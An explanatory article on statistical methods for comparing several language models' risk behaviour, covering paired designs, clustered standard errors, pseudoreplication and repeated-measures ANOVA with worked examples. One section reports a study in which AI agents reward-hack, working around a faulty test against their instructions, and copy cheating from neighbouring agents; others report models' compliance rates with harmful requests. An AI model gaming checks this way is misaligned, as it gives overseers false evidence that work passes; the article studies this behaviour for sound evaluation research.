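# Statistical comparison of risk-related behaviour across several language models

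## What is being compared when several models answer the same risk prompts?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, differ in how they respond when a request is dangerous, when a user is in distress or when a choice involves a gamble. Researchers study these differences by giving several models the same inputs, scoring the responses and testing statistically whether the gaps between models are larger than chance would produce. A risk prompt is an input chosen to show how a model behaves where harm or risk-taking is possible. A risk score is the number given to a response, and higher scores are worse except where noted.

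The data form a table in which each row is a prompt, each column is a model, and each cell holds the score of that model's response to that prompt. A cell often holds more than one score. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and many researchers collect several answers. A person or another language model judges each answer, and some studies use several judges per answer.

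### Published examples

The simplest kind of score records whether a model complied with a harmful request. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and kept one response per model for each prompt, 3,200 in all. A judge model sorted the responses into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. Merging full and partial compliance gives a score of 1 if the model delivered any of what the user asked for and 0 if it did not. The models complied 21% of the time overall, with rates from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode. In another 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request and there was no reply. Researchers have to decide how to treat these missing replies, and Li and colleagues excluded them from further analysis.

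Responses to a user in crisis usually call for finer scoring. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,044 messages from public mental-health datasets and collected three answers to each message from each model, for a total of 30,660 responses. A judge model rated every response three times on a scale from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), which produced 91,980 ratings. This graded score puts responses in order, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Subtracting each rating from 6 reverses the scale so that higher means worse.

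Yes-or-no judgments can also be combined into a nearly continuous score. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 crisis conversations and finalised a checklist for each. Each checklist has about ten weighted criteria, such as pointing to a particular crisis service. A model's score is the weighted share of criteria that its reply meets, from 0 to 1, and again higher is better. Here an empty reply scores 0, on the ground that silence is not a safe default for someone in crisis.

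In a gambling task, the model's answer can itself be the score, without a judge. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, told each of 50 models that it had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake. Each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average, so a player indifferent to risk would bet all $10, and a smaller bet indicates caution. The amount bet is a continuous score, and a higher one means more risk-taking, which is not obviously worse; Ouyang and colleagues see no right or wrong in it. They asked every model the question 100 times, so this part of their table is a single row with 100 answers in each cell.

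How much those repeats add depends on the model. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) ran six models through simulated drone flights, patient triage and investment, each ending in a decision on a five-step scale of riskiness. Among trials where the model rated the danger similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common decision at least 99% of the time in every task. Grok 4 did so only 66% of the time in triage, so one answer per cell would represent its behaviour much less reliably than Sonnet's.

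Readers also need enough information to reconstruct the table, which papers do not always provide. *Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models* (Santos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' replies to crisis disclosures on five yes-or-no behaviours. The paper lists 68 prompts in its methods but reports 30 scored responses per model, so it is unclear which prompts were used to calculate the averages.

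### A small invented table

The basic statistics are easier to follow with a table small enough to check by hand. The severity scores below are invented.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C | B minus A | C minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 8 | −1 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
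| **Mean** | **4** | **5** | **6** | **1** | **2** |

Model C averages 2 points more than model A. To judge whether luck in the choice of prompts could explain this gap, a researcher starts from the null hypothesis that there is no real difference between the models. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold.

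Suppose, as the null hypothesis, that C is as likely to score above A as below it on any prompt, and that the prompts are independent. Each row is then like a fair coin toss. C scores higher in all six rows, and the probability that all six would favour the same model, whether A or C, is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. This probability is the p-value. Researchers commonly call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, so 0.03 does not mean that C is 97% certain to be the riskier model.

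Counting tosses ignores the size of the differences. The six differences between C and A have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.894. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of prompts gives the standard error, 0.894/√6 = 0.365. This is the typical distance between the estimate of 2 and the mean that an endless supply of similar prompts would give.

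A 95% confidence interval extends about 2 standard errors on either side of the estimate in large samples, and 2.57 with only six differences. Here it runs from 1.06 to 2.94. If researchers repeated the study many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference, provided the differences follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

An effect size measures how large a difference is, apart from how certain it is. A two-point difference in severity is already an effect size, in the units of the scale. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the difference by a standard deviation. The result depends heavily on which standard deviation they use: here it is 2.2 with that of the differences and 0.8 with that of the scores, which is about 2.6.

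A p-value does not show how large the difference between systems is. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) compared three systems on the same 38 psychiatry questions, with scores for six qualities. The differences between systems had p-values below 0.001 for all six qualities, but the effect sizes varied widely. On a scale from 0 (no association between system and score) to 1, the effect size was 0.170 for the appropriateness of referrals, 0.336 for safety and 0.610 for accuracy. The study began with 50 questions but dropped 12 that one system had not answered, so its results cover only questions that all three systems could answer.

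### Why it matters that the prompts are the same

The calculations for C and A used the difference within each row, which is possible because every model answered the same prompts. This is called a paired design. All three models gave severe responses to prompt 6 and mild ones to prompt 1. Subtracting within a row removes this variation between prompts, which is unrelated to which model is worse.

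*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) likens giving several models the same prompts to testing the same patients before and after a treatment. If the two estimates were independent, the variance of their difference (variance is the standard deviation squared) would be the sum of their variances. In the invented table, the variances are 5.6 for A and 7.6 for C, for a sum of 13.2, but the actual variance of the differences is 0.8. A researcher who treated the columns as two unrelated sets of prompts would get a standard error of 1.48 instead of 0.365 and an interval from −1.3 to 5.3. The 2-point gap would then look compatible with no difference.

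Pairing helps, but it does not guarantee a clear ranking. Rein and colleagues compared 25 models by resampling their 718 conversations 10,000 times, using the same sample for every model each time. The leading model scored 0.884, with an interval from 0.875 to 0.893. Only 11 of the 24 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were statistically distinguishable from zero in the paired comparison, so the published results group the models into 12 bands.

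### Three claims that one table can prompt

"Model C is riskier than model A" may mean only that the two models differ on the prompts tested. It may instead mean that they differ on prompts of this kind, including ones nobody has written yet. If A and C are different types of model, a reader may also take it to mean that models of one type differ from models of the other.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of test items. Generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. They write about correct answers, but the same distinction applies to risk, where researchers can compare models' mean risk scores on the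 listed prompts or over a wider set of similar prompts. According to NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, some pairs of models in an analysis of 22 may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Models A and B in the invented table show how that can happen. If each model gives the same answers every time, B's mean on these six prompts is exactly 1 point above A's, and there is nothing to test. For prompts of this kind in general, the 1-point difference is only an estimate, with a standard error of 0.447 and a 95% interval from −0.15 to 2.15, which includes zero. B did worse on these six prompts, but they are too few to establish that it would do worse on others. The standard errors and intervals for C and A also concerned prompts of this kind in general, because they were calculated by treating the six rows as a sample.

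If answers vary from one run to the next, that variation makes the result on the six listed prompts uncertain too, but it can't be measured from a table with one answer per cell. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, describes an extreme case, restated here for risk. Suppose a model always fails on half the prompts and never fails on the rest. Its failure rate on that list is 50% every time the test is repeated, so the sampling error is zero. A standard formula that treats 100 such prompts as a random draw would still give a margin of about ten percentage points either side of the 50%. That margin is reasonable for generalising to prompts not on the list, but far too wide for the list itself.

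Papers do not always state which claim their intervals support, but readers can often infer it from the method. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) scored the responses of 21 models as safe or unsafe. On the toxic prompts of one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-7B produced unsafe output 29.71% of the time, plus or minus 3.50 points. Hasan and Biswas set the models to pick the likeliest next word at every step, so a rerun would give practically the same answers, and the 3.50 points make sense only as uncertainty about other prompts. Rein and colleagues also treat their conversations as a sample when they resample them.

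"Prompts of this kind" also needs a definition, which is easier to give for some studies than others. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, used software to generate 25 prompts for each of ten written safety policies, so his prompts are a sample of what that software would produce if run again. Li and colleagues built most of their set from ten prompts in each of 14 harm categories, which gives rare and common harms similar weight regardless of how often users ask about them. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues drew 2,044 messages at random from a collection of 239,606, but their classifier labelled 1,231 of them as no crisis. An average over all 2,044 would therefore describe mental-health messages in general more than messages from people in crisis.

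Claims about types of model need a different kind of evidence, because the sample size is then the number of models. Hasan and Biswas collected more than 7.1 million responses and concluded that safety behaviour is more stable within model families than across them. However, their test of the difference between families compared three Llama models with three Qwen models, and more prompts would not have enlarged that sample. The p-values were 0.07 for refusing harmless prompts and 0.14 for complying with harmful ones.

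Before running the test, researchers have to decide whether their claim covers only the prompts they used or all prompts of that kind. A developer who checks each release against a fixed list of known dangerous requests needs results for that list, so asking each request several times helps most. A health service choosing a model for people in distress needs to know how it will respond to messages that nobody has collected, and will learn more from adding new prompts than from repeating the old ones. Anyone who decides after seeing the results can pick the calculation that gives the narrower interval, and then describe the finding as if it covered every prompt of the kind.

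## Which responses count as independent evidence?

The formula for the invented table's standard errors divides by the square root of the number of prompts, which assumes that each prompt adds separate evidence. Larger studies have several counts that could be used in this formula. In the crisis-message study by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, each model has 18,396 ratings of 6,132 responses to 2,044 messages. Using the number of ratings instead of the number of messages would make a standard error a third as large.

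Two scores are independent if, once the model's average is known, knowing one does not help predict the other. Scores that share a prompt, a scenario or an origin are often not independent. A group of scores related in this way is called a cluster.

### How responses come to resemble one another

Repeated answers to one prompt are not independent evidence, even when their wording differs, because a prompt that produces a harmful answer once is more likely than other prompts to produce one again. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model answered 5,694 safety prompts five times each, then 150 times each in a separate run. When the researchers matched the first run against the second, only 181 of Qwen's 28,470 first-run answers were identical. Collecting 150 answers per prompt helps find failures that five answers miss, but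 it does not increase the number of prompts tested.

Two paraphrases of the same dangerous request test nearly the same thing, and researchers often produce them in bulk from a template. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that misbehave broadly after narrow training, has a test set of 195 entries that reduce to 75 prompts. Counting every row as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold for one of the study's measurements.

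A model's later replies in a conversation depend on its earlier ones, so one early lapse can lower the score of every later turn. Prompts from the same source, such as one author or one piece of software, may also share a topic or style that a particular model handles badly. This kind of similarity is the hardest to notice because the prompts can look quite different.

### Counting copies as evidence

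Pseudoreplication means counting dependent observations as independent evidence. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) uses the term for studies that analyse a model's responses as if each came from a different participant.

The invented table shows how duplicate scores can distort a significance test. A one-way analysis of variance calculates F, the ratio of the variation between the models' averages to the variation of scores within each column. For the table's 18 scores, F is 1.0 and p is 0.39. If each score appears ten times instead of once, the averages stay the same and the copies add no information about the models. But the analysis now has 180 scores, and it gives F(2,177) = 11.8 and a p-value of about 0.00002.

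Comparing the models prompt by prompt does not prevent this. With ten copies of each row, the standard error of the difference between B and A falls from 0.447 to 0.130. The 95% interval, which previously included zero, now runs from 0.74 to 1.26, so the difference appears conclusive.

Rerunning a test can have the same effect as copying the table. B scores worse than A on five of the six prompts, and the coin-toss calculation gives p = 0.22. If both models answer identically on a second run, the count becomes ten out of twelve and p drops to 0.04. After ten such runs, it is 50 out of 60 and p is below one in a million. *When LLMs get significantly worse* gives the general form of this argument. Identical reruns add no evidence, but if one model is ahead, adding enough of them can make the p-value arbitrarily small. The remedy is to average each model's answers to each prompt before testing,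 so that each prompt counts once. In the copied table, this restores the original six rows.

In practice, reruns are seldom identical, even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose its most likely next word. When the researchers in the same paper reran an unchanged Llama model, its score stayed the same on all 19,741 items of four benchmarks but changed on 6.6% of the items in a mathematics benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that agents working on software tasks varied across ten runs with identical settings at temperature zero, and one agent varied more at zero than at 0.6. Reruns can therefore add some information, and the amount depends on how much the answers vary.

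Published figures can also mix counts of prompts with counts of responses. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 describes a test with 328 prompts and five responses to each. In four cases the model produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats this as four prompts out of 328, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Dividing the four by all 1,640 responses would give 0.24%, but that would compare prompts with responses.

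### Variance between prompts and within them

Variation in a model's scores has two parts. Some prompts are more likely than others to bring out bad behaviour, and answers to any one prompt vary from run to run. For a single answer to a randomly chosen prompt, the two parts add up:

Total variance = variance between prompts + average variance between answers to one prompt

Repeated sampling reduces only the second part. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, showed how this affects the average score. With n independent prompts and K answers to each, the squared standard error is

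SE² = (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / K) / n

More prompts shrink both terms. More answers shrink only the within-prompt term.

Suppose, adapting an example from Miller, that the chance of a harmful answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. The between-prompt variance is then 1/12 and the within-prompt variance is 1/6. Taking two answers per prompt instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and taking four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

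With 100 such prompts and ten answers to each, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. Collecting more answers to each prompt could not reduce it below 2.9. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would give 1.6 points, half the correct value.

If a claim covers only the 100 listed prompts, variation between prompts does not contribute to the standard error. Separately generated answers then count as independent evidence, and the standard error is 1.3 points.

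Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the variation between answers. A model that gives a harmful answer 60% of the time at the normal setting, and a harmless one otherwise, will give the harmful one every time at temperature zero. Some of the variation has then moved from within prompts to between them, where averaging repeated answers cannot reduce it. In the evenly spread example, the between-prompt variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The test also measures the model at a setting that users may never encounter. When the whole response is a single word, such as a choice between two gambles, researchers can avoid sampling by reading off the model's probability for each word instead.

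### What pairing removes

Pairing reduces the between-prompt part. The variance of the difference between two models on the same prompts is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the two models tend to score high on the same prompts. For A and C in the invented table, the covariance is 6.2, and subtracting twice that from the summed variances of 13.2 gives the 0.8 found earlier. Their correlation, the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, is 0.95. If two models have equal variances and a correlation of 0.95, pairing their scores by prompt removes 95% of the variance that an unpaired comparison would have.

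Pairing, which subtracts two models' scores on the same prompt, removes the prompt's shared effect on both models. It does not remove the random variation in individual answers, because that variation is independent between models. Repeated sampling reduces this remaining variation, so a study can gain from using both methods. Pairing does not narrow the interval if the models' scores are uncorrelated, and it correctly widens the interval if one model tends to fail on prompts where the other is safe.

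Pairing responses to the same items usually reduces variance most when the models are closely related. *When LLMs get significantly worse* gives the example of two versions of a model that each answer about half the items correctly and disagree on about a tenth of them. Ignoring the pairing would overstate the variance of the difference in their accuracy fivefold.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both parts across more than 100,000 pairs of models and settings. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to reach p < 0.05. Either pairing or averaging over many answers reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

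Averaging several answers per question greatly improves precision because most of the uncertainty left after pairing comes from variation among answers to the same question. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the between-problem standard error of a paired difference was typically less than half the standard error from answer variation. It was about a sixth for two training runs that began from the same model and were tested on 500 software tasks. In that comparison, averaging over 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer per task.

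These proportions may not hold for risk prompts. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and the balance can change with the settings. On one programming benchmark, most of the variation was between answers to the same problem at a temperature of 0.8 and between problems at 0.2, with a similar total. Models also differ in how much their answers to the same prompt vary. When Sun and colleagues repeated identical drone-flight conditions 30 times each, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings of the danger varied by 0.0% of their average and Qwen3-Max's by 51.6%. A small pilot with a few answers to each prompt can show which kind of variation is larger before a researcher runs the full study.

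### Prompts that come in groups

Averaging repeated answers leaves one score per prompt, but those scores may still be dependent if several prompts share a template or scenario. Miller's clustered standard error, a method borrowed from the social sciences, allows for this. It starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for each pair of scores in the same cluster:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all pairs i ≠ j in the same cluster

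Here s̄ is the overall average, n is the number of scores, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If scores in the same cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products of their deviations are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. To compare two models, the researcher applies the same formula to the differences between their scores.

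In the copied table, with ten copies of each row, the ordinary standard error of the difference between C and A is 0.106, far below the 0.365 from six prompts. Treating each set of ten copies as a cluster raises it to 0.33, and further copying would barely change it. This is still below 0.365 because the formula slightly underestimates the standard error when there are only six clusters.

The correction can be large. Miller applied it to Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on a mathematics test with 250 questions translated into ten languages, and only 1.10 on another reading test.

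Before collecting data, researchers can forecast the cost of clustering with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

In this formula, m is the number of scores per cluster, and r is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. Dividing the total number of scores by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose a researcher writes ten templates, fills in each one 25 ways, and finds r = 0.1. The correlation is weak, but the clusters are large enough that the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 250 prompts carry about as much information as 74 independent ones.

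The same formula applies to repeated answers. In the evenly spread example, r is 1/3 and there are ten answers to each prompt, so the design effect is 4. The 1,000 answers give the same precision as 250 independent ones, which is why the correct standard error was twice the naive one.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked such forecasts against real results. In a set of school mathematics problems built from templates, r was 0.74. The standard deviation of scores across draws of 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. For software tasks grouped by project, r was 0.037. Because r varies this much, no default value is safe for risk prompts, and researchers need to estimate it from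 their own data or from earlier results on the same set.

The simple formula also underestimated how much the standard deviation grows when questions are drawn from ten templates instead of 100. It predicted a factor of 2.77, but the measured factor on fresh questions was 3.52. The 100-template draws had used up much of a limited pool, so they varied unusually little. When Qiu allowed for this, the predicted factor was 3.49.

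Groups of similar prompts are clusters in this sense only when the groups themselves are sampled. Qiu divided a mathematics benchmark into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When 12 whole combinations were drawn at random, scores varied widely, and the design effect described that variation reasonably well. When every draw kept the same mix of all 35, ordinary intervals were wide enough. How to treat the 14 harm categories used by Li and colleagues depends on the claim. If the claim concerns those 14 categories in fixed proportions, they are part of the design and the prompts within them are the sample. If it concerns harmful requests in general, the categories are themselves a sample of 14.

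Clustered methods become unreliable when there are few clusters. Lin's workflow gives about 20 clusters as the usual threshold, below which standard errors tend to be too small without a further correction. In Qiu's data, intervals from resampling whole templates covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. Intervals from resampling whole projects covered it 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, because variation between projects can't be estimated from a single project.

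### One model is not a hundred people

Psychological studies often compare repeated trials of a model with a sample of people. The spread of answers from 100 people shows how a population varies, because people differ in temperament and experience, while the spread from 100 trials of a model shows only how that model varies. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, grants that answers from separate sessions may be independent draws from the model's possible outputs, but they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. If a study analyses 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants, its uncertainty interval will be far too narrow for any claim about a population.

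A comparison with people can still be sound if it is limited to the model and gamble tested. The 100 bets that Ouyang and colleagues collected from each model can show whether that model's average bet on that gamble differs from the average of a group of people, but not how models in general compare with people or how the same model would treat other gambles.

Sun and colleagues compared six models with 100 people, running 100 trials of each model under varied conditions. When they tested whether models keep the same order of caution from task to task, the sample size was the number of models. Without Grok 4, the other five kept exactly the same order in all three tasks (p = 0.017). Running more trials could not have made that sample larger than five. Including Grok 4 changed the result, as the order in the drone task was then only weakly related to the order in the other two (p = 0.47 for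 each).

### Agents that see one another's work

In all these cases, responses are alike because they share a cause. Responses can also be dependent because one influences another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, in which AI agents cheat on programming tasks to pass an automated check. Each task had a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and the instructions forbade agents from working around it.

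In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, one agent was planted to cheat and 64 were planted to act honestly, which left 2,292 live agents across all the networks and 9,167 observations over four rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

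Those 9,167 observations are far from independent. If one agent cheats by chance in an early round, its neighbours may copy it, and their neighbours may copy them. That one chance event can change the result for a whole region of the network. No code passes between networks, so the network is the independent unit for comparing one kind of network with another.

Cheating reached 34% in networks with randomly placed links and 26% in those where an agent's neighbours were also linked to one another. Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect this 8-point gap, even with hundreds of agents on each side. Warnings from honest agents had a larger effect, holding cheating to 12% instead of 30%, but the 764 live agents on each side of that comparison came from only four networks. Vaid's standard tests compare conditions within each programming problem, which accounts for differences in difficulty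 but not for copying between agents.

In other experiments in the same paper, Vaid avoided this problem by giving separate agents a fixed record containing an earlier agent's cheat, so none could influence another. Most of these experiments had 84 agents per condition, six on each of 14 problems. The agents are independent evidence for a claim about those 14 problems, but the sample size is 14 for a claim about programming problems in general.

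### Naming the independent unit

Lin's workflow distinguishes the unit of observation, usually one response, from the experimental unit, the smallest thing that researchers sample or manipulate independently. In a study that compares several models, it defines the experimental unit as the model, which is right for conclusions about models in general. For a difference between two named models, the workflow recommends analysing the paired differences on each item, which makes the prompt the unit.

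The independent unit therefore depends on the claim being tested. Repeating the study to check that claim would require sampling some things again. The independent unit is the smallest of these that doesn't influence the others or share a newly sampled source with them. If two candidate units share a template or can see each other's output, the independent unit is instead the template or the group, respectively.

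| Claim | Independent unit | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| One model's failure rate on 100 listed prompts, with ten answers to each | Answer | 1,000 |
| The same model's failure rate on prompts of this kind | Prompt | 100 |
| The same, if the 100 prompts came from ten templates drawn from many | Template | 10 |
| Whether two model families differ, with three models from each | Model | 6 |
| Whether warnings reduce cheating in networks, with four networks on each side | Network | 8 |

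The test can then use one average score for each unit at the chosen level, or the individual scores with a method that accounts for clustering. The sample size to report is the number of units, with the number of responses given beside it.

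## When is analysis of variance suitable?

Comparing every pair of models takes three tests for three models and 120 for 16. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) instead starts with a single test, called an omnibus test, of the null hypothesis that all the models have the same mean risk score. Rejecting this hypothesis does not show which models differ, so researchers usually go on to compare pairs of models, with a correction for the number of comparisons.

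One-way ANOVA is suitable when each model answered a separate set of prompts, while repeated-measures ANOVA is suitable for a paired design, where every model answered the same prompts. The two tests lead to opposite conclusions on the invented table.

### Dividing up the variation

The 18 scores in the invented table have an overall mean of 5. Subtracting 5 from each score, squaring the results and adding them up gives 102, the total sum of squares. Repeated-measures ANOVA splits this total into three parts: one for models, one for prompts and a residual.

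The models' averages are 4, 5 and 6, which differ from the overall mean by −1, 0 and 1. Each average covers six scores, so the sum of squares for models is 6 × (1 + 0 + 1) = 12. The same calculation on the prompts' averages, which run from 2 for prompt 1 to 8.33 for prompt 6, gives 82.

The remaining 8 is the residual, the variation that the averages for models and prompts do not predict. For example, prompt 5 averages 1.33 above the overall mean and model B's average equals it, so the predicted score for B on that prompt is 6.33. B scored 5, which is the largest difference between a predicted and an actual score in the table.

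A mean square is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of values free to vary once the averages are known.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Prompt | 82 | 5 | 16.4 |
| Residual | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Total | 102 | 17 | |

The test statistic, F, is the mean square for models divided by a mean square for noise. If the models do not really differ, both mean squares reflect the same noise, so F tends to be close to 1.

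One-way ANOVA has no separate line for prompts, so their 82 joins the residual 8 in the denominator:

F(2,15) = (12/2) / (90/15) = 6/6 = 1.0, p = 0.39

Repeated-measures ANOVA leaves the prompts' share out of the denominator:

F(2,10) = (12/2) / (8/10) = 6/0.8 = 7.5, p = 0.010

The numbers in brackets are the degrees of freedom for the top and bottom of the ratio.

### Why removing prompt differences changes the answer

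The one-way calculation treats the difference between mild prompt 1 and severe prompt 6 as noise, which would be right only if each model had its own prompts. Repeated-measures ANOVA removes the effect that each prompt has on all three models, a technique called blocking.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, writes the repeated-measures model as

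score = overall mean + model effect + prompt effect + residual

and shows that with only two models, F is the square of the paired t-statistic, the mean difference divided by its standard error. For A and C, t is 2/0.365 = 5.48 and F is 30. Repeated-measures ANOVA therefore extends the paired comparison to more than two models.

In the invented table, blocking reduces the noise in the denominator from 6 to 0.8. Mandujano Reyes gives an example with real data, though it concerns capability rather than risk. Six small open models answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and their accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. One-way ANOVA gave F(5,8976) = 2.90 and p = 0.013. Treating questions as blocks gave F(5,7480) = 4.45 and p = 0.0005.

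Both p-values are below 0.05, so blocking strengthened the evidence but did not change the conclusion. Based on the ratio of the two F values, about 65% of the noise remained after blocking. Question difficulty was much less consistent across these models than prompt danger was across the invented models. A risk study could fall anywhere between these two cases, but blocking has little downside when there are many prompts.

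### How large is the difference?

The usual effect size for ANOVA is eta squared (η²), the share of the total sum of squares due to differences between the models. In the invented table it is 12/102 = 0.12. Many programs instead report partial eta squared, which excludes variation between prompts from the total and gives 12/(12 + 8) = 0.60. By a common rule of thumb, 0.06 to 0.14 is medium and anything higher is large, so the same scores can yield a medium or a large effect. A paper needs to state which version it used, and the difference between models in points on the risk scale is often easier to interpret.

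Eta squared (η²) also tends to be too high in small studies. If 18 unrelated scores came from three identical models, chance alone would give an average η² of 2/17, or about 0.12, the same as the value here.

In large studies, even very small differences can be statistically significant. In the MMLU-Pro comparison, the differences between models are clearly significant, but the one-way F corresponds to an η² of 0.0016, which means the models account for about 0.16% of the variation in scores.

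### What the tests assume

**Independence.** Repeated-measures ANOVA allows scores on the same prompt to be related, but it assumes that the prompts are independent. If several prompts share a template, a researcher can average each model's scores within each template, then run the test on one row per template.

Analysis of variance assumes roughly normal errors, and its p-values are exact only if the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. This matters with six prompts, because one extreme score can dominate the result and there is too little data to check the distribution's shape. It matters much less with hundreds of prompts, because averages of many independent scores are close to normal even when the scores are not, except when failures are very rare. Yes-or-no scores call for a check with methods designed for them. A rank-based alternative such as the Friedman test can help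 when a few extreme scores are a concern.

Ordinary one-way ANOVA assumes that the models' scores have equal variances and pools them into one estimate. If the models have equally large prompt sets, unequal variances usually do little harm. If the sets differ in size, the result can be badly wrong. Suppose model A answered 200 prompts and its scores had a standard deviation of 1, while model C answered 20 different prompts and its scores had a standard deviation of 3. Pooling gives the difference between their means a standard error of 0.31, when the correct value is 0.67. With ten times as many prompts in both sets, the pooled standard error would still be too small by about the same proportion.

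Welch's version of one-way ANOVA does not pool the models' variances. It weights each model's mean by its number of prompts divided by the variance of its scores, and it adjusts the degrees of freedom. It is a good default when models answered separate prompt sets, because the scores of models that almost always refuse vary much less than those of models that sometimes comply. However, it does not use pairing. On the invented table it gives F(2,9.9) = 0.86 and p = 0.45, so it misses the difference, as the ordinary one-way test does.

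**Sphericity.** Repeated-measures ANOVA needs a different kind of equality. For each pair of models, a researcher can subtract one model's scores from the other's and calculate the variance of those differences. Sphericity means that this variance is the same for every pair. In the invented table it is not:

| Pair | Variance of the differences |
|---|---|
| B minus A | 1.2 |
| C minus A | 0.8 |
| C minus B | 2.8 |

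These variances average 1.6, and the residual mean square is half of that, 0.8. The F test therefore uses one averaged noise level for every pair, which is too high for the pair A and C and too low for the pair B and C. Sphericity is likely to fail when some models are more alike than others, as when a study includes a model, its fine-tuned copy and an unrelated competitor. With only two models there is a single set of differences, so sphericity cannot fail.

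The Greenhouse-Geisser correction measures how far the data depart from sphericity and reduces the degrees of freedom to match. It starts from the table of variances and covariances of the models' scores. Subtracting each row's and each column's mean and adding back the overall mean gives a new table, S. For k models, the correction factor is

ε = (sum of the diagonal of S)² / [(k − 1) × sum of all squared entries of S]

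The factor is 1 under perfect sphericity and cannot fall below 1/(k − 1). Here it is 1.6²/(2 × 2.027) = 0.63. Multiplying both degrees of freedom by 0.63 changes them from 2 and 10 to 1.26 and 6.32. F remains 7.5, but p rises from 0.010 to 0.028. Six prompts are too few to estimate the factor well, but even if it were 0.5, the lowest possible value here, p would be 0.041.

If sphericity fails, an uncorrected test gives too many false positives, however many prompts there are. At the 0.05 level, the rate is about 7% with three models and a true correction factor of 0.63. At the lowest possible factor, it is about 8% with three models and 14% with six. The correction is a standard option in statistical software and reduces power only slightly when there are many prompts, so there is seldom a reason to omit it.

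Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommended the Friedman test over ANOVA for comparing machine-learning algorithms. Demšar considered non-normal scores a minor problem and violations of sphericity a more serious one. In the comparisons Demšar had in mind, each row of scores came from a whole data set, and there were usually well under 30 data sets. Non-normal scores are less of a concern in a study with hundreds of risk prompts, and the Greenhouse-Geisser correction deals with much of the sphericity problem.

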